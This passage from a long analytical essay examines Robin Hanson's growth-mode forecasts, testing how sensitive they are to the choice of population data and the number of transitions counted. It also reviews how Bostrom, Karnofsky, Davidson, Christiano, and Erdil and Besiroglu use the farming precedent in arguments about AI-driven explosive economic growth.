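The sum of exponentials also gives a date of 1963, based on the brief mode that doubled every 58 years. The ten dates span two centuries, and three had passed before Hanson published them.

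The two CES rows differ because industry and farming are complements in that fit. Industry had already doubled output more than nine times by 2000, more than farming or hunting ever did, even though the industrial term was still the smaller one. Under the second rule, counting starts only in 2020, when the industrial term becomes the larger one. Hanson gives no independent reason to prefer the second rule, and the 2008 article uses the first, so it describes the next transition as either "already overdue" or due by around 2075.

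The later dates also assume that industry will double every 6.3 years. The 2067 date comes from counting about 7.6 such doublings from 2020. If output keeps doubling every 15 years instead, the same number of doublings will last until about 2133.

Ege Erdil, in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, used nearly the same history to calculate probabilities instead of single dates. He took Hanson's figures of 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and assumed that the industrial phase had already lasted about 10. In his preferred model, a phase has the same chance of ending during each doubling, but nobody knows what that chance is. Starting from a standard prior that favours no particular rate, the probability that industry lasts at least *t* more doublings works out as

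(26.4 / (26.4 + t))²

where 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10. This gives a 14% chance that the phase ends within two doublings, or about 40 years at the rate Erdil assumed.

Erdil assumed a fixed 10% chance of the current phase ending per doubling, which gives a median of around seven more doublings. The formula allows for uncertainty about that chance and gives a median of about 11, or more than two centuries away. Erdil also tried a distribution that allows for very long phases, for which the same reasoning gives a median of about 175 more doublings. He rejected it partly because so much growth may be physically impossible. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from physics, and the two past phases are not enough to determine which distribution is right.

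### Changing the foraging figure

The farming ratio is the foraging doubling time divided by the farming doubling time. The farming doubling time is fairly stable across versions of Hanson's model, but published population guesses give very different foraging doubling times. The table varies only the foraging figure, keeping farming at 909 years and industry at 6.3 years.

| Foraging doubling time (years) | Basis | Farming speed-up | Next doubling time |
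|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | McEvedy and Jones's figure for *Homo erectus* | 880 | 2.6 days |
| 224,000 | Hanson's CES fit, May 2000 | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| 130,000 | Hanson's CES fit, March 2000 | 143 | 2.3 weeks |
| 58,000 | Growth from 25,000 to 10,000 BCE in Kremer's table | 64 | 5 weeks |
| 1,700 | Radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado | 1.9 | 3.4 years |

If the foraging economy's doubling time is set at the 1,700 years measured for foragers after the ice age, farming grew only about twice as fast as foraging, and the projected doubling time for the next growth mode is 3.4 years instead of 1.3 weeks.

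This calculation tests how much the ratio depends on the data chosen and does not estimate future growth. It compares foragers in one region, over a few thousand favourable years, with a world average for farming. Radiocarbon studies of farming populations also found growth of about 0.04% a year, so using such data for both eras would give a ratio close to 1. Hanson's ratio has a similar problem. It compares foragers across two million years and several ice ages with farmers who lived entirely in a warm period, so part of the 246 may reflect the change in climate.

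The choice of population data also affects how many speed-ups the sample contains. In the March 2000 table that Finney copied, the later of the two foraging modes grew only about ten times faster than the earlier one. A repeat of that speed-up would give a doubling time of seven months. The speed-up disappeared from the sample when Hanson changed his prehistoric figures.

### How many transitions are there?

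Only the changes to farming and to industry are transitions in economic output. Hanson's third case requires treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode of the same kind. The IEEE Spectrum article suggests an even earlier era in which the universe was growing, so the next transition could be the third or the fifth, depending on which eras are counted.

Adding the universe to the sequence of growth modes supports Hanson's claim that growth speeds up by a similar ratio at each transition, but undermines his claim that each mode lasts a similar number of doublings. In the 2004 essay, the distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years, about 300 times more slowly than the size of the largest brains did, and this ratio is close to the others. But the universe has barely completed one doubling, while brains completed 16. If both belong in the sample, the number of doublings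 in a mode hardly constrains the date of the next transition.

Hanson leaves language, fire, writing and cities out of his list of transitions between growth modes because he thinks they were part of the growth within a mode and did not raise the growth rate. This rule is reasonable, but the early data are too sparse to apply it. His series has no figure between 750,000 and 10,000 BCE, so it cannot show whether language made populations grow faster.

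In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson accepts that a revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, comparable to farming or industry, would contradict his model, in which foraging is a single mode. If such a revolution accounted for half of the 246-fold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, there would be two speed-ups of about 16-fold each, and either would imply a next doubling time of about five months. The later foraging mode would have doubled output only about three times before farming took over, so the estimates of timing would change too.

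Counting the rise of cities as a growth transition would add a much smaller speed-up to the set of precedents. Hanson notes that economists have modelled the rise of cities as a transition between two exponential rates. In Kremer's table, population growth roughly doubled after 4000 BCE, around the time the first cities appeared. If cities caused that increase and the next transition sped up growth by the same ratio, the new doubling time would be about three years.

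### Choosing only the large changes

A researcher who chooses transitions because they were large can still count how often very large changes have happened, as long as the record would reveal all of them. But the average size of those changes is a biased guide to the size of the next change in the growth rate, because the researcher has left out the small ones. If only speed-ups of more than a hundredfold qualify as new modes, every mode will be more than a hundred times faster than the last.

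Hanson determined the number of modes by fitting a curve to the data, not by setting such a threshold. But the sum of exponentials, which predicted later growth better, includes speed-ups of only 15-fold and fourfold.

One commenter on Erdil's essay argued that calling the eras "phases" suggests a common mechanism, when farming and industry may be separate events that had similarly large effects. Another suggested fitting Hanson's type of curve to random histories simulated with Roodman's accelerating model, and expected the simulated histories to show separate modes about as clearly as the real record does. Erdil agreed that this test was worth doing. If the second commenter is right, a researcher could find "transitions" in a process that has none, and their sizes would be no basis for projecting the size of the next one.

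### What two or three observations allow

Even if every transition does come from one distribution, two cases are far too few to estimate its spread well. If the logarithms of the speed-ups are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance, we can calculate a range that should contain the next speed-up 95% of the time. For Hanson's two output ratios, 246 and 144, that range runs from about 0.5 to 68,000. The table shows 6.3 years divided by the limits of such ranges.

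| Speed-ups in the sample | 95% range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Farming and industry (May 2000) | 50 minutes to 12 years |
| The same, plus brain growth | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| The March 2000 draft's three speed-ups in output | 30 minutes to 190 years |

The upper limit of 12 years is longer than the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years, so the two output transitions do not show that growth would speed up in the next mode. Adding brain growth makes the range far narrower, but only because its ratio happens to be close to the others. The apparent precision of Hanson's forecast therefore depends largely on brain growth, which is not an economic observation. When older population data replace the newer guesses, three observations constrain the forecast less than two did.

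These ranges account only for the uncertainty from having so few cases. They treat each ratio as exact, although the farming ratio alone could be several times larger or smaller.

Even a larger sample would leave open whether the same causes are at work. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to extending a pattern in outcomes past a change in whatever produced it. His example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer power, which depended on engineers who think at human speed. He would not expect the same pace once much faster minds designed the chips. Hanson's series runs from evolving brains to foragers, farmers and factories, and he offers no common cause that would make the ratios equal. Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the sequence did not continue. The reply, evidently Hanson's, put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. This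 is much less confident than a forecast stated in weeks suggests, but it still gives the pattern at least even odds of continuing, based on very few cases.

### The record since 2000

The published parameters of the CES fit also imply that the world economy should have grown by about 5.0% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2026. Growth would keep rising toward 11.6% a year, the rate at which the economy doubles every 6.3 years.

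Actual growth has been slower. World output grew by 3.3% in 2024, according to the *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and by an estimated 3.4% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the IMF expected 3.1% growth for the year.

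A fair comparison with Hanson's series should include De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. That brings recent growth to about 4%, still well below 5.7%.

The shortfall is not decisive, because the fit implies that growth should rise by less than one percentage point in 26 years, and a recession or a pandemic could hide such a change. But growth is below the fit's prediction by more than twice that amount, and it has not been rising. AI Impacts found that the acceleration of earlier centuries had reversed over the last 50 years. The fit's final doubling time of 6.3 years, which is the starting point for every forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks, therefore looks less likely than it did in 2000.

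When Hanson tested the CES model on data up to 1900, the industrial crossover moved 40 years later, to 2060, but the estimate of industry's eventual doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. But both estimates extrapolate to a rate that the world has never sustained, so their agreement shows that the fit is stable, not that it is correct. The 2060 crossover may fit recent data better, since it implies growth of about 4.5% in 2026 if the CES power is the same as in the full fit.

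The test also covers only a transition that had already begun by 1900. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the industrial mode from the farming one, which is closer to what Hanson attempts.

### Evidence against assuming constant growth

A rough version of that harder test favours Hanson. Suppose someone in the farming era had known about the two earlier speed-ups, of about 150-fold and 246-fold, and applied his rule. Output was doubling every 909 years, so they would have forecast a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode, compared with an actual figure of 15 to 20 years so far. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, the new mode would have taken over around the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late. The forecast would have been wrong about both speed and date, but far better than assuming that output would keep doubling every 909 years.

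This success is weaker evidence than a real prediction, because Hanson devised the rule after seeing the industrial acceleration. But it illustrates the best defence of the method, which is that assuming constant growth is also an extrapolation, and one that has failed badly before. Erdil similarly told his critics that any forecast needs some model, and that he thought the usual ones were even less reliable over thousands of years.

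Roodman defends such exercises as an outside view, a forecast based on how often similar things happened before rather than on the details of the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they combine the outside view with those details. Roodman expects much of the outside view's value to come from making forecasters re-examine their assumptions, and does not think it should always override a forecast based on the details.

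Karnofsky takes a similar position on Cold Takes. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but considers Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess if they do. He uses the history mainly to answer people who demand exceptional evidence for any forecast that breaks with steady growth. He argues that either separate modes or continuous acceleration is enough for that purpose, though separate modes make the case somewhat weaker.

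This defence requires much less than the forecast in weeks. Suppose a forecaster gives Erdil's model a 50% chance of applying and otherwise expects no transition. The chance of a transition within two doublings falls from 14% to 7%, which is still high enough to matter for plans that cover several decades. But the same argument provides almost no evidence about how fast the economy would grow after a transition.

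Hanson's model also leads to a singularity if new modes keep arriving, as Roodman noted. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and grows 150 times faster than the last. If the next one doubles every two weeks, it will last 16 weeks. Its successor will last about 18 hours, and the one after that about seven minutes. The next mode and all its successors together will take less than 17 weeks. Output grows 256-fold in each mode while the growth rate rises 150-fold, so the sequence behaves on average like a superexponential curve with a *B* of about 0.9, which accelerates more strongly than one with Roodman's own estimate of 0.55.

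Hanson thinks the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, so he does not expect the series of growth modes to continue forever. He asks only whether a world that has seen several growth modes might see one more. But if the series must end, the distributions behind his forecast cannot stay the same forever, and the past transitions do not show whether they will hold for the next one.

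## How forecasts of AI-driven growth use the farming precedent

Forecasters can argue that AI will speed up growth by pointing to a causal mechanism rather than extrapolating from earlier growth modes. In Kremer's model, a feedback between population and ideas sped up growth until richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do the work of people, including research, higher output can again add more workers, who can produce more ideas. The best-known forecasts differ in how much they rely on this argument and how much on the historical record, so farming is central to some and nearly absent from others.

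### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson uses farming as direct evidence. In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he extends his sequence of foraging, farming and industry to another age, which he expects to begin within the next century if the pattern holds. He suggests that brain emulation could cause it. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model that responds as the original would.

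The historical pattern does not identify what would cause the next transition. At a seminar reported by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Hanson called AI only "a good guess". In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would raise total output only slightly. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, and much of the rest reflects past labour, so only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up the whole economy. Farming fits this reasoning, since getting food was a large part of a forager's work. But Hanson argues from modern income shares, and his conclusion would be the same if farming had never raised the growth rate.

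Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculated how fast an economy with machine workers might grow. In his simplest model, the growth rate of output is

(growth of technology + human labour's share × population growth + computers' share × rate at which computers get cheaper) / (1 − computers' share − share of other capital)

The shares measure how much each input contributes to production. Hanson sets them at 25% for human labour, 2% for computers and 50% for other capital. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Under these assumptions, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

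Once computers are cheap enough to replace people, investors buy them as workers. Human labour's share falls to zero and computers' share rises to 27%. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If jobs worth 5% of production still require humans, perhaps because customers want a human to serve them, output doubles every 27 months.

Growth speeds up in this model because workers can be made out of computers, which get cheaper very quickly, and not because of extra ideas, since technology improves at a fixed pace. Hanson also tried a version in which technology and computers improve with experience. In that version, reducing human labour's share from 25% to 24.1% cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 24% made growth accelerate without limit. A model this sensitive can show that very fast growth is possible, but its exact rates mean little.

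Hanson uses history only to argue that readers should not dismiss such fast growth out of hand, and farming plays no part in these equations. He cites his 1998 projection, whose median forecast was that world output would shift around 2025 to doubling every one or two years. World output grew by only about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, so the projected date was too early.

In the same year as that projection, Hanson published a far more cautious article, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He argued that production needs many inputs, so a technology that improves one of them soon runs into shortages of the others. Investors also start each project as soon as it offers a competitive return. To speed up growth greatly, a technology would have to improve even the worst project that anyone undertakes. Hanson thought no single technology was likely to do this quickly, though the combined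 effect of many might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half. The article's historical figures begin in 1750, while the long series that includes farming suggested a transition within decades. The two forecasts also use different models, so the farming data cannot account for all of the difference.

### Bostrom's opening chapter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks from machines far more intelligent than people, begins with Hanson's growth modes. They imply that in the next mode the economy would double about every two weeks.

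Bostrom illustrates the acceleration of growth with the time needed to add enough output to support another million people at subsistence. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BCE, and it takes ninety minutes today. The comparison overstates the acceleration, because a larger population adds each million sooner even at the same percentage growth rate. The figure for 5000 BCE is also doubtful, since Kremer's table shows population rising from 5 million to 7 million over the following thousand years, or one million every 500 years.

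None of this affects Bostrom's main argument about intelligent machines in *Superintelligence*, where farming is only an illustration. He says at the start of the chapter that he places little weight on the pattern, and later that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

### Karnofsky's copying machine

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky explains the feedback argument by imagining a comic-strip machine that instantly copies adults. A machine that turned output into more people would restore the loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Karnofsky argues that advanced AI, or detailed computer simulations of people, could have the same effect.

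In his worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of output in the first year. Making one more copy of a person takes 10 units, and the 100 people's ideas raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total. If ideas stay proportional to population, annual growth in output rises from 15.5% at the start to 38% after nine years, and output nearly doubles in the fourteenth year. With the population fixed at 100, growth would stay at 5%.

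The example assumes that ideas never become harder to find. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that they might, in which case population has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

The start of farming does not appear in this argument. Karnofsky says that models with the full loop fit the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that researchers dispute this. By 5,000 years ago, people in some regions had already been farming for millennia. In a later note on Cold Takes, he argues that even if the historical data don't fit, technologies like the Duplicator could still produce accelerating growth, because mainstream growth theory implies it. If he is right, the central argument does not depend on evidence about ancient populations.

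In Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that today's growth is unusually fast by historical standards and cannot last for even another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would grow about 3 × 10^70 times larger in 8,200 years, a multiple that probably exceeds the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up until it reaches a limit, or end in collapse. The arithmetic rules out 2% growth forever, but it gives no reason to expect growth to speed up before it slows down. Karnofsky relies on the long history of acceleration, including the farming era, to make an explosion seem plausible.

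### Davidson's two trends

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gives good reason to rule out world output growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, which he called explosive growth. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether its forecasts of powerful AI were too extreme.

Davidson starts from two trends that suggest different forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while growth in world output has sped up over the last 10,000 years. In Roodman's series, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred. These dates are less reliable than they look, because the earliest depends on the disputed population figure for 5000 BCE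 and growth after 1400 partly reflects recovery from the Black Death.

Economists who forecast growth to 2100 mostly extend the recent steady trend. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not ask about explosive growth or AI. Their answers are good evidence that economists do not expect a break from the recent trend by default, but much weaker evidence that economists had considered and rejected the possibility of machines that replace workers.

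Davidson accepts that models of accelerating growth stopped working after about 1880, when higher output no longer led to larger families, so he does not simply extend the accelerating trend either. He thinks these models would become relevant again only if AI could replace human workers. He puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives his overall estimate of more than 10%. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows more slowly.

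The farming era supports this forecast because it covers most of the period when the feedback between people and ideas is supposed to have worked. It also helps Davidson answer the objection that 30% growth is far above anything seen before. A forecaster who ruled out growth above the previous maximum would have been wrong in 1400 and again in 1900. Davidson gives the change from foraging to farming a much smaller role, mentioning it in a footnote as a possible earlier jump in growth that would make another easier to believe.

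### Where farming enters Erdil and Besiroglu's review

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They cite the long-run acceleration of growth as support for the theory that more people produce more ideas, but note that Garfinkel and Roodman disagree about how well the data fit. They would still find the basic argument persuasive if the theory described history poorly.

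Farming does enter one of their calculations. Erdil and Besiroglu count the fall in birth rates as one obstacle that stopped growth from accelerating, and it appeared after growth had risen about 30-fold from its farming-era rate, or 1.5 factors of ten. They then use a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how rarely it has happened. The chance that another obstacle appears before growth rises by one more factor of ten is

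1 / (1 + past acceleration in factors of ten) = 1 / 2.5 = 40%

If the calculation starts from foraging instead, with Hanson's foraging rate, growth has sped up by about four factors of ten and the chance of an obstacle falls to 20%. With the rate that Zahid and colleagues found for foragers in Wyoming and Colorado, the chance is 35%. The size of the farming transition makes a moderate difference to this estimate, whereas in Hanson's projection it changes the next doubling time from weeks to years. Erdil and Besiroglu lower the 40% estimate anyway after considering particular obstacles such as land and energy.

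### When the feedback is strong enough

Completing the loop does not guarantee acceleration, because each round of investment might add less than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for this. Suppose that

output = technology × inputs^β

where the inputs are everything that people can produce more of by investing, such as machines and AI workers. If β is 1, doubling these inputs doubles output. If something else is scarce, such as land, β is below 1.

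Research adds a second effect. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It is small if ideas quickly become harder to find. Growth accelerates when

β + r > 1

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States imply an *r* of about 0.32, so acceleration requires a β above 0.68.

Suppose, for example, that AI can do all human work but land and other fixed resources keep β at 0.9. Doubling the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^0.9, or 1.87. Research effort also doubles, which eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or 1.25. The two effects together multiply output by 2.33. Because output more than doubles, the next round of investment can be proportionally larger than the last, and growth speeds up.

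The table shows the same test applied to other economies. The figure of 70% for labour's share of production in the modern economy comes from Erdil and Besiroglu. The farming economy is based on Kremer's example, in which land's share is a third.

| Economy | β | β + r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern, with the number of workers fixed | 0.30 | 0.62 | Growth does not accelerate |
| Farming, with population following output | 0.67 | 0.99 | Growth is almost exactly exponential |
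| AI does all work, some resources are fixed | 0.90 | 1.22 | Growth accelerates |
| AI does all work, nothing else is scarce | 1.00 | 1.32 | Growth accelerates faster |

The farming case fits poorly with the claim that AI would bring back an old pattern of accelerating growth. At modern rates of return to research, the feedback among farmers would have been slightly too weak to speed up growth, and the result would have looked like Hanson's steady farming mode. Those rates may not apply to early farmers, who may have found useful ideas much more easily than modern researchers do. But the argument about AI does not require growth to have accelerated in the farming era. Land takes a smaller share of modern production, so the feedback in an AI economy could more easily be strong enough to speed up growth.

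Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to explosive growth that needs no new ideas. If an AI system that does one person's work costs little enough, investment can expand the workforce by 30% a year. They estimated the cost at about $15,000 per worker at 2023 computing prices, assuming that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain. At that price, an economy would have to invest about 20% of its output to sustain this growth, which is a normal rate. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assumed, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling hardware prices reduce the investment required.

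### How far the comparison with farming holds

Farming affected growth through different inputs than AI would. Farming increased the amount of food people could get from a piece of land. It increased labour only indirectly, as more children survived, and increased the supply of ideas even more indirectly. AI would add to labour and research directly, but it would not by itself create more land or energy.

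However much food farmers had, they could not double their numbers in much less than a generation. AI Impacts points out that output doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, unless machines can do people's work. Factories could build AI workers far faster than parents can raise children, which would remove this limit. The farming era therefore supports the idea that more workers can lead to more growth, but it cannot show how fast growth would be without the limits of human reproduction.

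Farming also spread slowly. Farmers moved into new land and foragers gradually adopted their methods. In Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' model of Denmark, farmers took more than four centuries to outnumber foragers. AI software can spread almost immediately. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson imagines that the first emulated brain might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. A company could also train a few machine workers intensively and copy the best of them, whereas each farmer had to learn separately. But the workforce could not grow as quickly as the software can spread, because chips, power stations and robots still have to be built.

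Farming took thousands of years to change world growth, but much of that time reflects the distance between regions and the slow growth of families. It is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI transition would take. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using only the ratio of the transition's length to the previous doubling time, but the two past transitions give very different ratios. In Hanson's fit, the switch to farming took about 1% of the foraging economy's doubling time, and the switch to industry took nearly half of the farming economy's. The latest doubling of world output took 19 years, so these ratios imply an AI transition of about ten weeks or nine years.

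How suddenly growth changes also depends on whether the new sector needs the old one. Farming competed with foraging for land and labour, and farmers could grow in number without foragers' help. AI currently depends on human engineers, power companies, chip factories and customers. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson treats most tasks as complements, so that doing one better raises the value of the others, but he treats humans and machines as substitutes within each task. While machines do only a few tasks, they make the remaining human work more valuable. This stage resembles his account of industry. If machines then become able to do a very large number of tasks at about the same time, substitution outweighs this effect and economic growth speeds up. Only this later stage resembles his account of farming.

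### Christiano's measure of a sudden takeoff

Forecasters who agree that AI will speed up growth may still disagree about how much warning there will be. To make this disagreement precise, Christiano proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would see a dramatic change before the most extreme growth began. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without that warning.

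The same test works for any period. For example, a doubling in 1,000 years is sudden if no doubling in 4,000 years came first. The clearest case AI Impacts found in the historical record was between 4000 and 3000 BCE, in the early farming era. In Kremer's table, population doubles in that millennium from 7 million to 14 million. It would have been a little over 4 million in 8000 BCE, so it had not doubled in the previous 4,000 years. The industrial acceleration was more gradual. In Hanson's sum of exponentials, the doubling time of output moved towards 58 years over much of the 18th and 19th centuries, well before output began doubling every 15 years.

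Farming is the main historical precedent for a fast takeoff, but the example depends on some of the least reliable population estimates. If 11 million people were alive in 4000 BCE instead of 7 million, the population did not double in the next thousand years, and farming is not an example of a fast takeoff.

Under Christiano's test, even a transition as gradual as the industrial one, by Hanson's measure, would narrowly count as fast if the new economy doubled every few weeks. In Hanson's gradual scenario, growth is about 6% in 2041 and then 8%, 14%, 50% and 150% in the next four years. Output first more than doubles within a calendar year in 2045. Over the previous four years, it grows by a factor of 1.06 × 1.08 × 1.14 × 1.5 = 1.96, just short of doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff.

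### Objections to explosive growth

#### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does most tasks extremely well but cannot do a few essential ones, those few could limit growth across the whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can remain steady even when machines do nearly all tasks.

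Erdil and Besiroglu reply that partial automation could still raise output enormously. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and all labour and capital move to the other 10%, so that each of those tasks gets ten times as much of both. If the tasks complement one another to a degree that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, output rises 100-fold. At 30% a year, that rise takes about 17 and a half years, so growth would be explosive only if the automation happened within that time.

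Output rises only eightfold if a quarter of tasks still need people and the tasks complement one another more strongly. Spread over 20 years, that is about 11% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth, for example if AI systems are so unreliable that people have to keep making the important decisions. Their calculation also assumes practically unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks, but they estimated that all the world's hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

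#### Physical limits

Land, energy and raw materials must eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output might therefore grow nearly a hundredfold even without any gains in efficiency, which leaves room for a period of explosive growth, though not a very long one.

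The speed of construction may limit growth before the total supply of resources does. Davidson notes that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for decades, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be three times as fast. He also points out that bacteria and some companies grow by more than 30% a year. Companies are a weak comparison because they can hire workers and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but says he has spent little time on the question.

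#### Ideas that become harder to find

Over the last century, steady income growth has required ever more researchers. Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, reply that their models already include this difficulty by setting *r* to 0.32. Acceleration is still possible because the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones. This reply depends on *r* staying near its past value. If ideas became so scarce that *r* fell to 0.05, acceleration would require β to be above 0.95, and even a modest shortage of land or energy would prevent it.

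#### Regulation

Governments could restrict the training of AI systems, ban them from certain jobs or limit the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could delay growth but probably would not prevent it for decades, because the economic and military rewards of using AI would be so large. They suggest the closest precedents for regulating such a powerful technology are the tools of early farming and the Industrial Revolution, but all their evidence comes from industry. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and England eventually gave up.

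The farming precedent doesn't help predict whether regulation could slow AI-driven growth, because no government at the time could have restricted farming. Modern governments are far more powerful, and the most advanced AI systems depend on large data centres that inspectors can find. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes regulation easier for now, but they expect enforcement to become harder as training gets cheaper.

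### What output figures can show about an AI transition

World output growth, at only about 3% in 2026, has not yet accelerated. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic data and found none. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about 20 years, but thought it was weak evidence about later dates.

Official figures could miss some of what AI produces, because statisticians are slow to include new kinds of products and mostly leave out free services. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such gaps could hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

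AI has improved much faster than the economy has grown. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2020 study which estimated that better software halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision every 16 months, and a 2022 study which put the figure at nine months. Davidson suggests that the rapid growth of machine learning could be an early sign of explosive growth.

Better AI research may not raise output elsewhere at the same pace, since a drug still needs clinical trials and a factory still needs machinery. If the feedback were restored, productivity would rise across the economy, and AI would produce enough additional output to pay for more AI.

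Slow output growth and rapid AI progress can occur together early in a transition, because a fast-growing sector barely affects total output while it is small, as with early farming in Hanson's model. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of world output and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. World growth is 3.1% in the first year, 3.7% in the fourth and about 12% in the eighth. But the figures for the first four years would be the same if the sector then stopped doubling, as most fast-growing industries eventually do. Output data from 2026 therefore show that explosive growth has not begun, but not whether it is a few years away.
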